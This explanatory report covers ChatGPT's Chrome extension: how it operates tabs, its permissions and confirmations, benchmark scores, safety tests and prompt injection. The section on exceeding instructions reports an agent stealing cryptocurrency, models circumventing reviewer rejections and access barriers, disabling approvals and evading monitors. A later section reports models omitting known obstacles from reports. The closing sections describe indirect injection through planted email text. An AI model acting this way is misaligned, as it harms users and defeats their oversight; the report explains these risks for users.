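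OpenAI recognises this problem in Computer History, a related product that records activity in chosen apps and websites. The company tells users to pause collection during sensitive communications unless the people involved have agreed. The risk is smaller in Chrome because the extension reads tabs on request, while Computer History collects continuously. But the friend has the same interest in being asked, and the user can easily protect it by closing the tab or mentioning only the relevant tabs.

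Plugins are the clearest exception to "read-only", because they let ChatGPT change something in another service without clicking in any tab. On 27 October, OpenAI released iCloud plugins on all plans that can find emails and update calendar events. A user in Chat could ask ChatGPT to read the time of a concert from an open tab and move a dinner in their calendar to make room for it.

The information can also reach other people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise at Edu* (2026), a Filipino edition of its release notes, describes how organisations can let ChatGPT create reminders and upload files in Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI added this in June, before Work mode existed, so it didn't depend on that mode. With such a plugin, colleagues could see a summary of a confidential tab, by mistake or because hostile text on a page misled the model.

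Approval requests provide some protection. By default, ChatGPT can read from connected apps in these workspaces without asking, but it asks before an action that could have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* (2026), a Tamil edition of the notes. It is unclear whether moving a dinner would count as meaningful. Administrators can instead require ChatGPT to ask before any change.

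## Work mode: acting in open tabs

In Work mode, ChatGPT operates the user's tabs in small steps. It looks at the page again after each one, because a single click can change everything on the screen.

### How ChatGPT operates a page

An agent operates a web page by repeating a loop:

1. The extension collects the current state of the page, as text and structure, as a screenshot, or both. The model on OpenAI's servers receives it.
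2. The model compares the page with the user's request and chooses an action, such as typing a surname into a field.
3. The extension performs the action in the tab.
4. The extension collects the new state of the page, and the model checks whether the action worked before it chooses the next one.

This outline is partly an inference, because OpenAI doesn't describe the loop in the manual for the Codex version. The loop is consistent with what the extension can send to the model and with the extension's access to Chrome's page debugger, which can send clicks and keystrokes to a page.

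The page's structure is the browser's record of the headings, links, buttons and fields on the page. With it, the model can pick out the field labelled "Work email" without finding it in a picture. A screenshot is better for charts and seating plans, and it shows when a cookie banner covers a button, but the model then has to work out exactly where to click.

Older automation tools follow a fixed script, such as clicking a set position on the screen. That works well on pages that rarely change, as 郑 explains in *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an analysis for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. An agent can cope with a button that has moved, but it plans before it has seen most of the pages involved. A form may turn out to have a second page, or the workshop the user wanted may be full. The model then has to revise the plan and ignore earlier notes in the conversation that are no longer true.

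Failed actions are the hardest part of the loop. If ChatGPT clicks "Next" and nothing happens, a required field may be blank, the site may be slow, or ChatGPT may have clicked the wrong thing. Each cause needs a different response, and clicking again on a slow site could submit the form twice. 郑 describes the same problem for agents in general, but notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how GPT-6.2 makes these decisions.

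### Tab groups, background work and files

ChatGPT keeps the pages for a task in a Chrome tab group, which is a set of tabs under one label. Each conversation has its own group, so a user with two tasks running can see which tabs belong to each. If Chrome is closed, ChatGPT can open it.

ChatGPT can work in several tabs at once in the background, as Neowin reported of the Codex version. For example, it could check three contractors' websites while the user writes an email in a fourth tab.

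Tabs that ChatGPT uses in the background still share cookies with the user's other tabs in the same Chrome profile, so if the user signs out of a website or switches accounts there, the same may happen in ChatGPT's tab. The user is also less likely to notice a mistake in a tab they aren't looking at. Because the extension runs in the user's browser, a task will probably stall when the laptop goes to sleep.

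File uploads require Chrome's additional file access setting, and the user has to restart the task after turning it on. OpenAI also tells desktop app users to keep "Work locally" selected when a task needs files on their computer. Uploading a file requires more care than typing because a website may keep the file as soon as it arrives, even if the user then removes it from the form.

### Choosing between plugins, browsers and Computer Use

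ChatGPT has five main ways to act on apps and websites, and each one reaches different things.

| Tool | What it can reach | Which accounts it uses | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin | One connected service | The account the user connected | Find an email in Gmail |
| Chrome extension | Websites and open tabs in the user's Chrome profile | Accounts already signed in there | Update a customer record in Salesforce |
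| Built-in browser | Websites inside the desktop app | Its own sign-ins | Test a website under development |
| Cloud browser | Websites on a remote computer | Its own sign-ins | Look for an appointment while the user's computer is off |
| Computer Use | Desktop apps | Whichever account the app is using | Find over-budget categories in a Numbers spreadsheet |

A plugin is usually the best choice when it supports the task. It calls a dedicated function, such as "search messages", so ChatGPT doesn't have to find a search box and read the results off a page. OpenAI describes roughly this preference for Codex, which uses a plugin when a dedicated one exists, Chrome when it needs a signed-in website, and the built-in browser for sites running on the user's own computer. Users can choose the tool themselves by typing @Chrome, @Browser or @Computer in the request.

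Computer Use has the widest reach on the user's computer, but it is more disruptive in a browser because it takes over the window while it works.

The cloud browser became a more serious alternative to the extension on 25 August, when it began to work on signed-in websites. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the process. When ChatGPT reaches a supported login page, it pauses and shows the user a secure form. A separate review model first checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing. The password then goes directly to the remote browser, and the user may also have to enter a security code. The session lasts until it expires or the user clears the site's data, so later tasks can use the same login.

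MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* points out that the cloud browser keeps the agent away from the user's own tabs, cookies, history and passwords. That makes it the safer option for a task on one website, since an agent that makes a mistake can't reach a payroll page open in another tab. It also keeps working after the user shuts the laptop. But some websites that work normally in the user's own browser block automated visitors from the cloud, so the user has to try another site or open the page in their own browser.

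Site tools, which OpenAI added on 31 August, would solve some of the problems of clicking and typing. They rely on a proposed web standard called WebMCP. An event site could, for example, provide a function that takes an attendee's name and email address, so the agent wouldn't have to work out which box each belongs in. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists updating a shopping cart and editing a shared whiteboard as uses. An arrow appears in the address bar when a page has tools and turns blue while ChatGPT uses them.

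Site tools don't work through the extension, so a user who wants them has to open the website in the built-in browser and probably sign in again. The website also has to provide a tool that fits the task. For most signed-in sites, ChatGPT in Chrome will therefore keep reading the page and pressing its buttons.

### Filling in a registration form

OpenAI's sample prompt about event registration is a good example because it includes the instruction to "stop before submitting", and almost everything before that point is easy to correct.

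Suppose the user, Priya, has a brief for a two-day conference. She wants to attend Tuesday's accessibility workshop and wants the organiser to send the invoice to her company's finance team. The brief gives her work email and the finance team's address, but not her phone number or dietary requirements. The form asks for both of these and a badge photo.

| Step | Can Priya undo it? | Likely error |
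|---|---|---|
| Read the brief | Yes, nothing has changed | Missing a condition, such as a price limit |
| Open the form | Yes | Using Priya's personal account |
| Enter names and email addresses | Usually, by editing the fields | Putting the finance address in the attendee field |
| Choose the workshop | Usually, though the site may reserve a place | Picking a similar session on Wednesday |
| Handle the missing phone number and diet | Usually, by editing the fields | Inventing an answer |
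| Upload the photo | Not reliably | Attaching the wrong file |
| Press "Next" to see a summary | It depends on the site | Submitting the form early |
| Stop and report back | Yes | Calling the form complete when something is missing |
| Priya presses "Submit" | Only if the organiser allows changes | Overlooking an earlier mistake |

Users can easily miss that they are signed in to the wrong account, because the form can still look correct. If Priya is signed in to the event site with her personal account, the ticket may go to her personal inbox, whatever address ChatGPT types in the email field. She should check the account name at the top of the page before ChatGPT starts.

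The form's own checks catch only some errors. They can reject a blank box or an email address without an @ sign, but they will accept the finance team's address as Priya's because it is a valid address. Someone has to compare the form with the brief to catch errors like that. 郑 makes a similar distinction between requirements that a program can test, such as whether every field is complete, and those that need judgement, such as whether the source material supports an answer.

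Required fields can lead the model to invent details. If a form requires a phone number, ChatGPT can't continue without typing something, so it might use a number from an old conversation or make one up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the company's September model, says Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, if the user doesn't reply, it goes ahead with what OpenAI calls sensible assumptions, but waits on consequential decisions. A model might treat "no dietary requirements" as a sensible assumption, but it would be a bad one for someone with a nut allergy.

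Early submission is the only error in the example that defeats the user's explicit instruction, and it can happen even when ChatGPT tries to follow the words "stop before submitting". On some forms, pressing Enter in a text field submits the whole form, and a button marked "Continue" may complete the registration instead of opening a summary. Some websites also save what visitors type before they press anything, so ChatGPT can obey the prompt exactly and still give the organiser Priya's details.

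Priya could use a more careful prompt: "Use only facts from the brief. Leave anything else blank and list it for me. Stop on the page with the last field, and don't press Continue." She would spend a little more time at the end, but most of the likely errors would become blanks she can see.

Grouping tabs needs much less care. If ChatGPT puts a museum page in the group for restaurants, the user can drag it out, and nobody else sees the mistake. In the store listing for its Codex version, OpenAI also offered to "organize and clean up" tabs, which could include closing them. Closing tabs is slightly riskier because Chrome can reopen a closed tab but may not restore a half-written comment.

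By contrast, once ChatGPT sends a message, the recipient may read it within seconds, and an apology or correction doesn't undo that. In OpenAI's Apple Messages plugin, ChatGPT by default asks the user to approve both the text and the recipients, according to OpenAI's release notes for August. ChatGPT can rewrite a draft any number of times, so for anything important, it is sensible to have it write the draft and then send the message yourself.

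### How often agents succeed

GPT-6 Astra's launch post has the fullest set of computer-use scores for the GPT-6 family. OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline set | Complete long tasks on a computer without internet access | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete difficult computer tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% |
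| AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows | 41.4% | 18.1% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Find the right place to click in a screenshot | 92.7% | 76.9% |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 91.5% | 90.4% |

OSWorld 2.0 is the closest benchmark to what Work does in a browser. The 72.6% OpenAI reports for Astra is a partial score, which gives credit for completing part of a task, so it isn't the share of tasks Astra finished. A partly completed registration is of little use to someone who asked for a finished one. The tasks take roughly 40 minutes each for Astra and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, much longer than most forms, so a short form should go better than the score suggests. But the offline set leaves out live websites, with their logins, pop-ups and unexpected redesigns.

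BrowseComp mostly tests research. A model can do well on it without filling in a field, which may be why the two models' scores are so close. The improvement on AutomationBench is much larger, but even Astra scores well under half. OpenAI also reports that Astra and an update to the Codex software together finished tasks in Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure doesn't measure how often the agent got the tasks right.

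Each score is the model's best at any reasoning setting, and OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment or through its developer interface. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what happens in a user's Chrome tab. Many people will use a smaller model in Work, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which may do worse than Astra.

OpenAI has since released newer models. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it promises better computer use and fewer output tokens. According to 郑, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, a test of complex work in fields such as consulting and finance, and used 22% fewer output tokens. That is encouraging for Work in general, but GDPval doesn't test operating websites.

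A long task can fail often even when each step is very reliable. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that *n* steps all succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, 20 steps all succeed about 82% of the time:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Almost one registration in five would then contain at least one error. At 99.9% per step, the chance of completing 20 steps without an error rises to 98%, so a small improvement in each step makes the whole task much more reliable.

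Real errors are correlated. If ChatGPT starts in the wrong account, many of the later steps will be wrong for the same reason. When errors cluster, more runs have none, so with the same 1% error rate at each step, the share of perfect runs can be as high as 99%. The minimum is 80%, which occurs if no run has more than one error. The loop's final check also helps. If ChatGPT fixed half of its errors, the share of perfect runs in the independent case would rise from 82% to about 90%.

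By the same calculation, a high score for clicking doesn't guarantee success on a long task. If every step were as hard as a ScreenSpot-Pro item, Astra would get through 20 clicks without a miss only about 22% of the time. Ordinary forms are far easier because they have large buttons and the extension can read their labels.

### When the agent exceeds its instructions

An agent can also do something the user never authorised, even with no attacker involved. This usually happens when the permitted route to its goal is blocked and it finds another one.

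Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports that an agent in a test needed cryptocurrency to pay a transaction fee, so it wrote a script to find accounts whose secret recovery phrases were public and took the money from one of them. This is an extreme case, but an agent could also overstep in milder ways to complete a browser task. If a registration form requires a membership number that the user's instructions don't include, the agent might look for one in the user's email or sign the user up for a membership.

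OpenAI has tested how often AI models cause harm of this kind, using computer tasks it selected because they tended to provoke bad behaviour. A second post called *GPT‑6 Astra*, written for business customers, gives examples such as exposing confidential information, sharing a dashboard too broadly and deleting data. In these tests, GPT-6 Astra had a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

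These rates are probably much higher than in everyday use, because the tasks were deliberately difficult and the models ran without the confirmations that ChatGPT users normally see. Adding an automated reviewer that checks risky actions cut Sol's rate from 22.0% to 4.3%, but Astra's only from 2.4% to 1.8%. The reviewer seems to catch the kinds of mistakes that Astra no longer makes and to miss most of the ones Astra still makes.

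Another test gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task to see whether they would go beyond their authorised target. OpenAI based it on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but the hacking task is quite different from booking a conference.

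OpenAI supplemented training with monitoring when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The monitoring covers all use of the model that involves tools, including operating a browser. Automated classifiers check the model's written reasoning and its actions for signs that it is doing something unauthorised. If they find any, ChatGPT may pause or stop the conversation so the user can decide what to do. OpenAI warns that this sometimes interrupts legitimate work.

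OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to try. In a simulation of ordinary work, using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation matters more to browser users, since few of them will ask ChatGPT to hide its reasoning, but the evasion tests show that the monitors can miss a task that goes wrong.

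The incidents OpenAI has disclosed support that caution. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. A month later, the day after the Chrome announcement, Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

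Newer models don't always behave better. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report and finds that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its users and developers intend. Mowshowitz is less reassured than OpenAI, partly because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in someone's email account.

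The same report found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described their work. Priya could get a message that the form is ready, with no mention that the site rejected her badge photo. Some users instead get unnecessary questions. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, quotes the reviewer Theo Browne, who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for a video game. After two hours, it stopped to ask which of two obscure file names one of its own helper agents should use. Such questions waste time, but Priya might not discover an omitted obstacle until she arrives at the conference, so she should check the form itself before she submits it.

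## Permissions: what the user approves, and when

ChatGPT's access to a user's Chrome tabs depends on three kinds of approval. At installation, Chrome prompts the user to grant the extension certain technical permissions. ChatGPT prompts the user for approval to use a particular website, and it may prompt them again just before a consequential step, such as a payment.

The later requests are more specific, but their enforcement is weaker. Chrome itself blocks an extension that lacks a permission. Site approval relies on OpenAI's software to check a list of websites. Confirmation before a payment usually depends on the model identifying when to stop and ask.

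### Chrome's install prompt

OpenAI's manual for the Codex version lists eight permissions that Chrome may show during installation:

| Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Access the page debugger | Inspecting a page, taking screenshots, clicking and typing |
| Read and change all your data on all websites | Reading and altering any page the user opens, including private pages behind a login |
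| Read and change your browsing history on all your signed-in devices | Seeing or deleting records of visited pages, including pages from a phone that shares its history with Chrome |
| Communicate with cooperating native applications | Exchanging messages with programs outside Chrome, such as the ChatGPT desktop app |
| Manage your downloads | Starting, tracking and cancelling downloads |
| Read and change your bookmarks | Seeing, adding, editing and deleting bookmarks |
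| View and manage your tab groups | Creating, naming and rearranging groups |
| Display notifications | Showing alerts |

The debugger permission lets an agent act in the browser, though its name suggests a tool only programmers need. Anthropic requests the same permission for its Claude extension and tells users that it lets Claude control the browser.

The permission to read and change "all your data on all websites" covers whatever a page shows the user, such as a bank balance or a half-written email. *Codex for Chrome* (2026), a guide for programmers, warns that the extension works with the user's full Chrome identity, including cookies, login tokens and passwords that Chrome fills in. The permission limits what the extension can reach, and OpenAI's own rules determine what it uses.

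The permission to communicate with native apps lets the extension work outside the browser, where an extension otherwise mostly stays. It also lets the desktop app start a task in Chrome. OpenAI says in its store listing that ChatGPT can also use the computer's file system from the extension if the user has connected it, so a single task can involve both a web page and a folder of private documents.

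The user has to accept every permission on Chrome's list or not install the extension. Google's *Declare permissions*, a guide for extension developers, recommends optional permissions wherever an extension can work with them, because they give users more informed control. An extension can request these after installation, when it needs them, and they can cover individual websites. If OpenAI used them for site access, Chrome could block the extension from websites the user hadn't approved, even if OpenAI's software made a mistake. The drawback would be another browser prompt for each new site.

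OpenAI also has to declare in the store what kinds of data the extension handles. Its list includes health and financial information, login details, personal communications, location and web history. This is probably just an accurate description of a tool that can read any page, but the list is much easier to understand than the term "page debugger".

### Approving a website

By default, ChatGPT asks before it interacts with each new website, which it identifies by host name. In June, OpenAI let users allow the site for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. Digital Matters, citing the October documentation, describes the options as allowing once, allowing a site or allowing all sites. "Once" probably still means for the current chat, in which case a single approval could cover dozens of actions.

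Sites that the user always allows go on an allowlist, and sites that ChatGPT shouldn't use go on a blocklist. Removing a site from either list only makes ChatGPT ask again, so someone who wants to keep ChatGPT away from their bank's site needs to add it to the blocklist.

In the June version, the setting for all sites was called "always allow browser content". OpenAI marks it "Elevated Risk". OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* explains that this label warns of dangers the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, most often prompt injection. OpenAI's standard warranties for generally available services don't cover features with this label, so a user who switches off the site prompts may also give up some contractual protection.

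Browsing history has its own approval and the same warning label. If a user asks ChatGPT to find a couch they looked at last week, it must ask permission before searching the history. That permission covers only the one request, and there is no option to always allow it. The restriction is sensible because a history can contain search terms and the addresses of internal company pages, and relevant entries can enter ChatGPT's context. OpenAI still promises, in the listing it updated on 2 December, that ChatGPT will always ask before referring to browsing history.

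### Confirming an action

OpenAI has used action confirmations since its early browser agents. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the safety report for one of them, lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among its protections, alongside monitoring and refusals of high-risk tasks. For the current products, OpenAI describes the confirmations in different detail depending on the browser:

| Step | Chrome extension | Cloud browser | Site tools in the built-in browser |
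|---|---|---|---|
| Referring to Chrome history | Always asks | Has no access to it | Not specified |
| Uploading or downloading a file | Always asks | Not specified | Not specified |
| Making a purchase or payment | Not specified | Asks | Asks |
| Confirming a booking | Not specified | Asks | Not specified |
| Sending a message | Not specified | Asks if it could create a commitment or be hard to reverse | Asks |
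| Deleting data | Not specified | Asks if it could be hard to reverse | Asks |
| Sharing personal information | Not specified | Not specified | Asks |

The extension's column is based on the December store listing and the June manual. OpenAI doesn't mention purchases or messages in the listing, and refers more generally to ChatGPT's "own confirmations" in the manual.

The payment and booking examples come from OpenAI's help article on the cloud browser. OpenAI also says there that users still need to review important actions on a website they have allowed. That is the right rule for any browser, but OpenAI states it specifically for the cloud browser.

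ChatGPT very probably asks before purchases in Chrome too. In its article on site tools, OpenAI says these tools follow the same confirmation requirements as other browser tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a confirmation policy, on by default for users, that sets when the model should pause, for example before a purchase or "certain communications". Because the policy covers only "certain" communications, ChatGPT may send some messages without asking.

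The policy is a set of written instructions to the model. OpenAI tested its effect in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and other applications. The tasks were deliberately treacherous, with ambiguous requests and similar-looking files, but each had a safe solution. The table shows how often two models caused several kinds of harm:

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
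|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy prevented about four in five unauthorised transactions but only about a third of unauthorised messages, probably because a purchase has an obvious last step, while a message can look like an ordinary part of the task. Astra made far fewer mistakes even without the policy, which removed only about an eighth of them. Most of Astra's remaining mistakes apparently occur when the model doesn't classify the action as needing approval.

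A confirmation is also only useful if the agent accepts a refusal. In another OpenAI test, after an automated reviewer rejected an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. Both models were more likely to try to get around barriers such as "access denied" errors. Astra looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs, and Sol did in 64%. These were mostly low-stakes situations, and the models ran without OpenAI's other safeguards.

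The agent can weaken the approval system. In OpenAI's simulation of its own Codex tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests. Without asking the user first, Astra gave the helper every available action in its connected services and turned off approval for individual actions. Severe cases like this were very rare, with only 34 flags in the whole simulation.

### What meaningful consent requires

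Clicking "Allow" is meaningful consent only if the user knows what they are approving, the approval is specific, and they can withdraw it. European data protection law sets similar conditions for consent to the use of personal data.

Chrome's install prompt is neither clear nor specific. Few people know what a page debugger does, and "all websites" doesn't limit access to particular sites. Users can easily end the extension's access by removing it. Site approval is easier to understand, but users can't tell from a host name what ChatGPT will do on the site.

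Withdrawing a site approval takes more effort than giving one. Users approve a site with a click during a task. To remove the approval, they are directed by OpenAI to open the Computer Use settings in the desktop app and select Manage next to Chrome. Someone who works only in side chat may never have seen that page. Withdrawing approval also doesn't undo anything ChatGPT has already read or sent.

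The biggest gap in site approval is in webmail, where none of the site options OpenAI describes allows reading but not sending. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT in Work mode to find a hotel's check-in time in their email, and allows the webmail site for the current chat. Later in the same chat, they write, "Let them know I'll be late." ChatGPT already has permission to use the site, so if it picks the wrong recipient, only an action confirmation would let the user catch the mistake before the email is sent.

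OpenAI has solved this problem for connected apps. *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes the "Allow read actions" setting, which lets ChatGPT read without asking but makes it ask before any change. Another level covers low-risk actions. OpenAI says actions such as sending an email, deleting a file or changing security settings may need further review. A user who wants ChatGPT only to look things up in Gmail is better off using the Gmail plugin with "Allow read actions" than opening Gmail in a tab. Chat mode is another option, since ChatGPT can't operate tabs there.

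A host name can also cover pages of very different sensitivity. An online shop may keep product reviews, the customer's past orders and a saved payment card under www.example.com. A user who approves the shop so that ChatGPT can compare reviews also approves the account pages, even if they didn't think of them. Similarly, an online office suite may keep a public event programme and a confidential salary plan on the same host.

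Approving each page separately wouldn't work well, because page addresses change constantly and the user would face even more prompts. It is better to open public pages somewhere the user isn't signed in, so that ChatGPT has no account to reach. The built-in browser works for this if the user hasn't logged in to the shop there.

Choosing "all sites" to stop the prompts is weak consent, because the approval isn't specific and the user's reason for giving it has nothing to do with most of the sites it covers. Suppose someone is comparing 15 suppliers' websites and allows all sites after the sixth prompt. They wanted ChatGPT to use nine more supplier websites, but the setting also covers their bank's website, their doctor's and every other site they visit next year.

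OpenAI could offer an option in between, such as approval for a list of sites in one task. The cloud browser has a related option, "Auto approve", where ChatGPT checks each address and asks the user only if the site seems unsafe. OpenAI's manual for the extension doesn't describe an equivalent. Users can reduce the number of prompts by always allowing only the few low-risk sites they use every week.

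None of these settings can provide consent from other people, such as a friend whose message ChatGPT reads in an open tab, and the friend has no way to opt out. In Work, ChatGPT can also act on what it reads, for example by copying a colleague's reason for missing a meeting into a shared spreadsheet.

People have always let secretaries and spam filters read their mail, and a sender arguably gives up some control by sending a message. This is a fair argument for letting ChatGPT read a delivery notice or a meeting time, but it is much less convincing for a message about an illness, where the sender chose one person to tell. OpenAI's confirmation before sharing personal information helps a little, but it goes to the user rather than the sender.

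### Do people read the prompts?

Research from before AI agents gives good reason to doubt that people read permission lists. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) reports an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of another 25. At the time, Android showed an app's permissions before installation, much as Chrome does for extensions. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. In the survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

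But people don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings and a tenth of Firefox's, but past 70% of Chrome's warnings about problems with a website's encryption certificate. The study measured real behaviour, though it couldn't show whether a person who continued had read the warning and had a good reason.

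Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user by default before it edits files or runs many types of commands. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. It also described approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. If nearly all the requests are reasonable, a careful user should approve nearly all of them, and users refused about one in 14. To measure attention, researchers would have to include some requests that users ought to refuse and count how many they approve. The figure does show how approving can become a habit. If one request in 200 is harmful, a person who approves everything makes the right choice 99.5% of the time and gets very little feedback that anything is wrong.

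Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when needed instead of approving each step. Watching is harder in Chrome when ChatGPT works in background tabs, and stepping in after a message has been sent is too late to stop it.

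These rates come from programmers reviewing commands, so they may not carry over to people using the extension to book a dentist appointment. Still, some ChatGPT users clearly find confirmations tiresome. *ChatGPT Confirm Reviewer*, a Chrome extension by krutskix, can click ChatGPT's confirmation buttons automatically, and comes with a warning to use this only in trusted chats. Automatic clicking defeats the purpose of the confirmation, though the tool's existence doesn't show how common the habit is.

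### The case for fewer prompts

If people stop reading prompts after the tenth, removing the harmless ones may make the rest safer. Software could handle routine decisions and leave the user the few requests that deserve attention. The browser-warning study offers some support, since most people heeded malware warnings, which they would seldom see. But those warnings also differed from the certificate warnings in design and wording, so rarity may not be why people heeded them.

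OpenAI's workplace tests provide more direct support for choosing carefully when to ask the user for approval. The confirmation policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unwanted outcomes by more than half without making the model ask about every click. But OpenAI tested whether the model stops at the right moments, so the results don't show how well tired people judge the requests they receive.

Both companies are already moving toward automatic review. By default, Anthropic's Claude side panel screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs approval. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude still asks before it downloads a file or enters potentially sensitive information, even on sites the user always allows. For files and commands on the user's computer, OpenAI offers an automatic review of requests for additional access. OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese edition of its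 permissions guide, describes this review and warns that it can make mistakes.

Those mistakes are the main argument against relying on fewer prompts. In Anthropic's test, the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it rarely interrupts people. But when such a system misses a harmful action, the user doesn't even get a prompt they might skim.

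The better approach is for the extension to act without asking when an action is easy to undo, and to ask every time when it isn't. It can open a public page or group tabs without separate approval, but it should ask before sending or deleting anything, making a payment, or sharing private information, even on a site the user always allows.

The content of a permission request matters as much as its timing. OpenAI's rule for sharing sensitive information through site tools is a good model. Immediately before sending, ChatGPT must explain what information it will share, where the information will go and why, and ask for approval, even if the user already approved the website or the task. For an email sent from a Chrome tab, that would mean showing the sending account, the recipients and the final text, so that the user can catch a wrong name even if they read no other prompt that day.

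## Attacks through web pages and through the extension

Prompt injection is the main security risk of letting ChatGPT work in a signed-in browser. An attacker plants text in a page, message or file, and the model treats it as instructions from its user. The model can then send the user's files to the attacker, even if the user asked for a harmless task on a website they trust.

### Phishing, software flaws and prompt injection

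In phishing, an attacker deceives a person, for instance with a fake login page. A software flaw is a mistake in a program, such as a browser bug that lets one website read another's data, and the developer can usually fix it with an update. In prompt injection, the attacker deceives the model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the attacker doesn't need to exploit a browser flaw or fool the user.

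In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to summarise their unread emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. A person would probably find this strange and ignore it. An agent that follows the instruction uses the user's own account, on a website the user has approved, to do something the user never asked for.

This is an indirect injection, because the instruction arrives in content from a third party. In a direct injection, the person typing in the chat tries to override the developer's rules. People who use ChatGPT in their own tabs mainly need to worry about indirect attacks, which are harder to stop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct attacks but failed more often against attacks that came through tools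 and outside content.

### Why models confuse page text with instructions

A language model receives OpenAI's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Labels mark where each part came from, and the model is trained to give the user's request more weight than a page. But this is only a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

Language models don't separate commands from data as firmly as databases can, which is why OpenAI considers it difficult to guarantee protection. A program can send a database its command and a customer's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command, whatever the data contains.

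Many instructions on web pages are legitimate, so telling ChatGPT to ignore them all wouldn't work. In the conference example, the registration form might say to enter dates with the day first, and Priya's brief is also full of instructions. ChatGPT has to follow both but ignore a line on the same page that asks for her bank details, so it has to judge what Priya would want.

The planted text may also be invisible to the user. Anthropic describes an email with instructions in white text on a white background, and its *Piloting Claude for Chrome* mentions hidden form fields and tab titles. If ChatGPT looks at the list of open tabs before choosing which to read, a hostile title could enter its context even when the user's question is about another page.

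### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An injection is most dangerous when an agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information to someone else. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If one of the three is missing, the attacker can't steal private data this way, though they may still do other damage.

Signed-in tabs easily supply all three. Webmail does so on its own, since a mailbox is private, anyone can send a message to it, and the agent can send one out. The table shows how the combination varies with the task:

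| Task | Private data | Text from strangers | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise unread email in Work mode | The mailbox | Any message in it | Sending an email |
| Update a customer record from call notes | The customer database | Fields that customers filled in | Messages and other websites |
| Compare three couches in Chat mode | Chat history and memories | Shop pages and reviews | Searches and plugins |
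| Read a public page while signed out | Whatever the user typed | The page | Forms and links |

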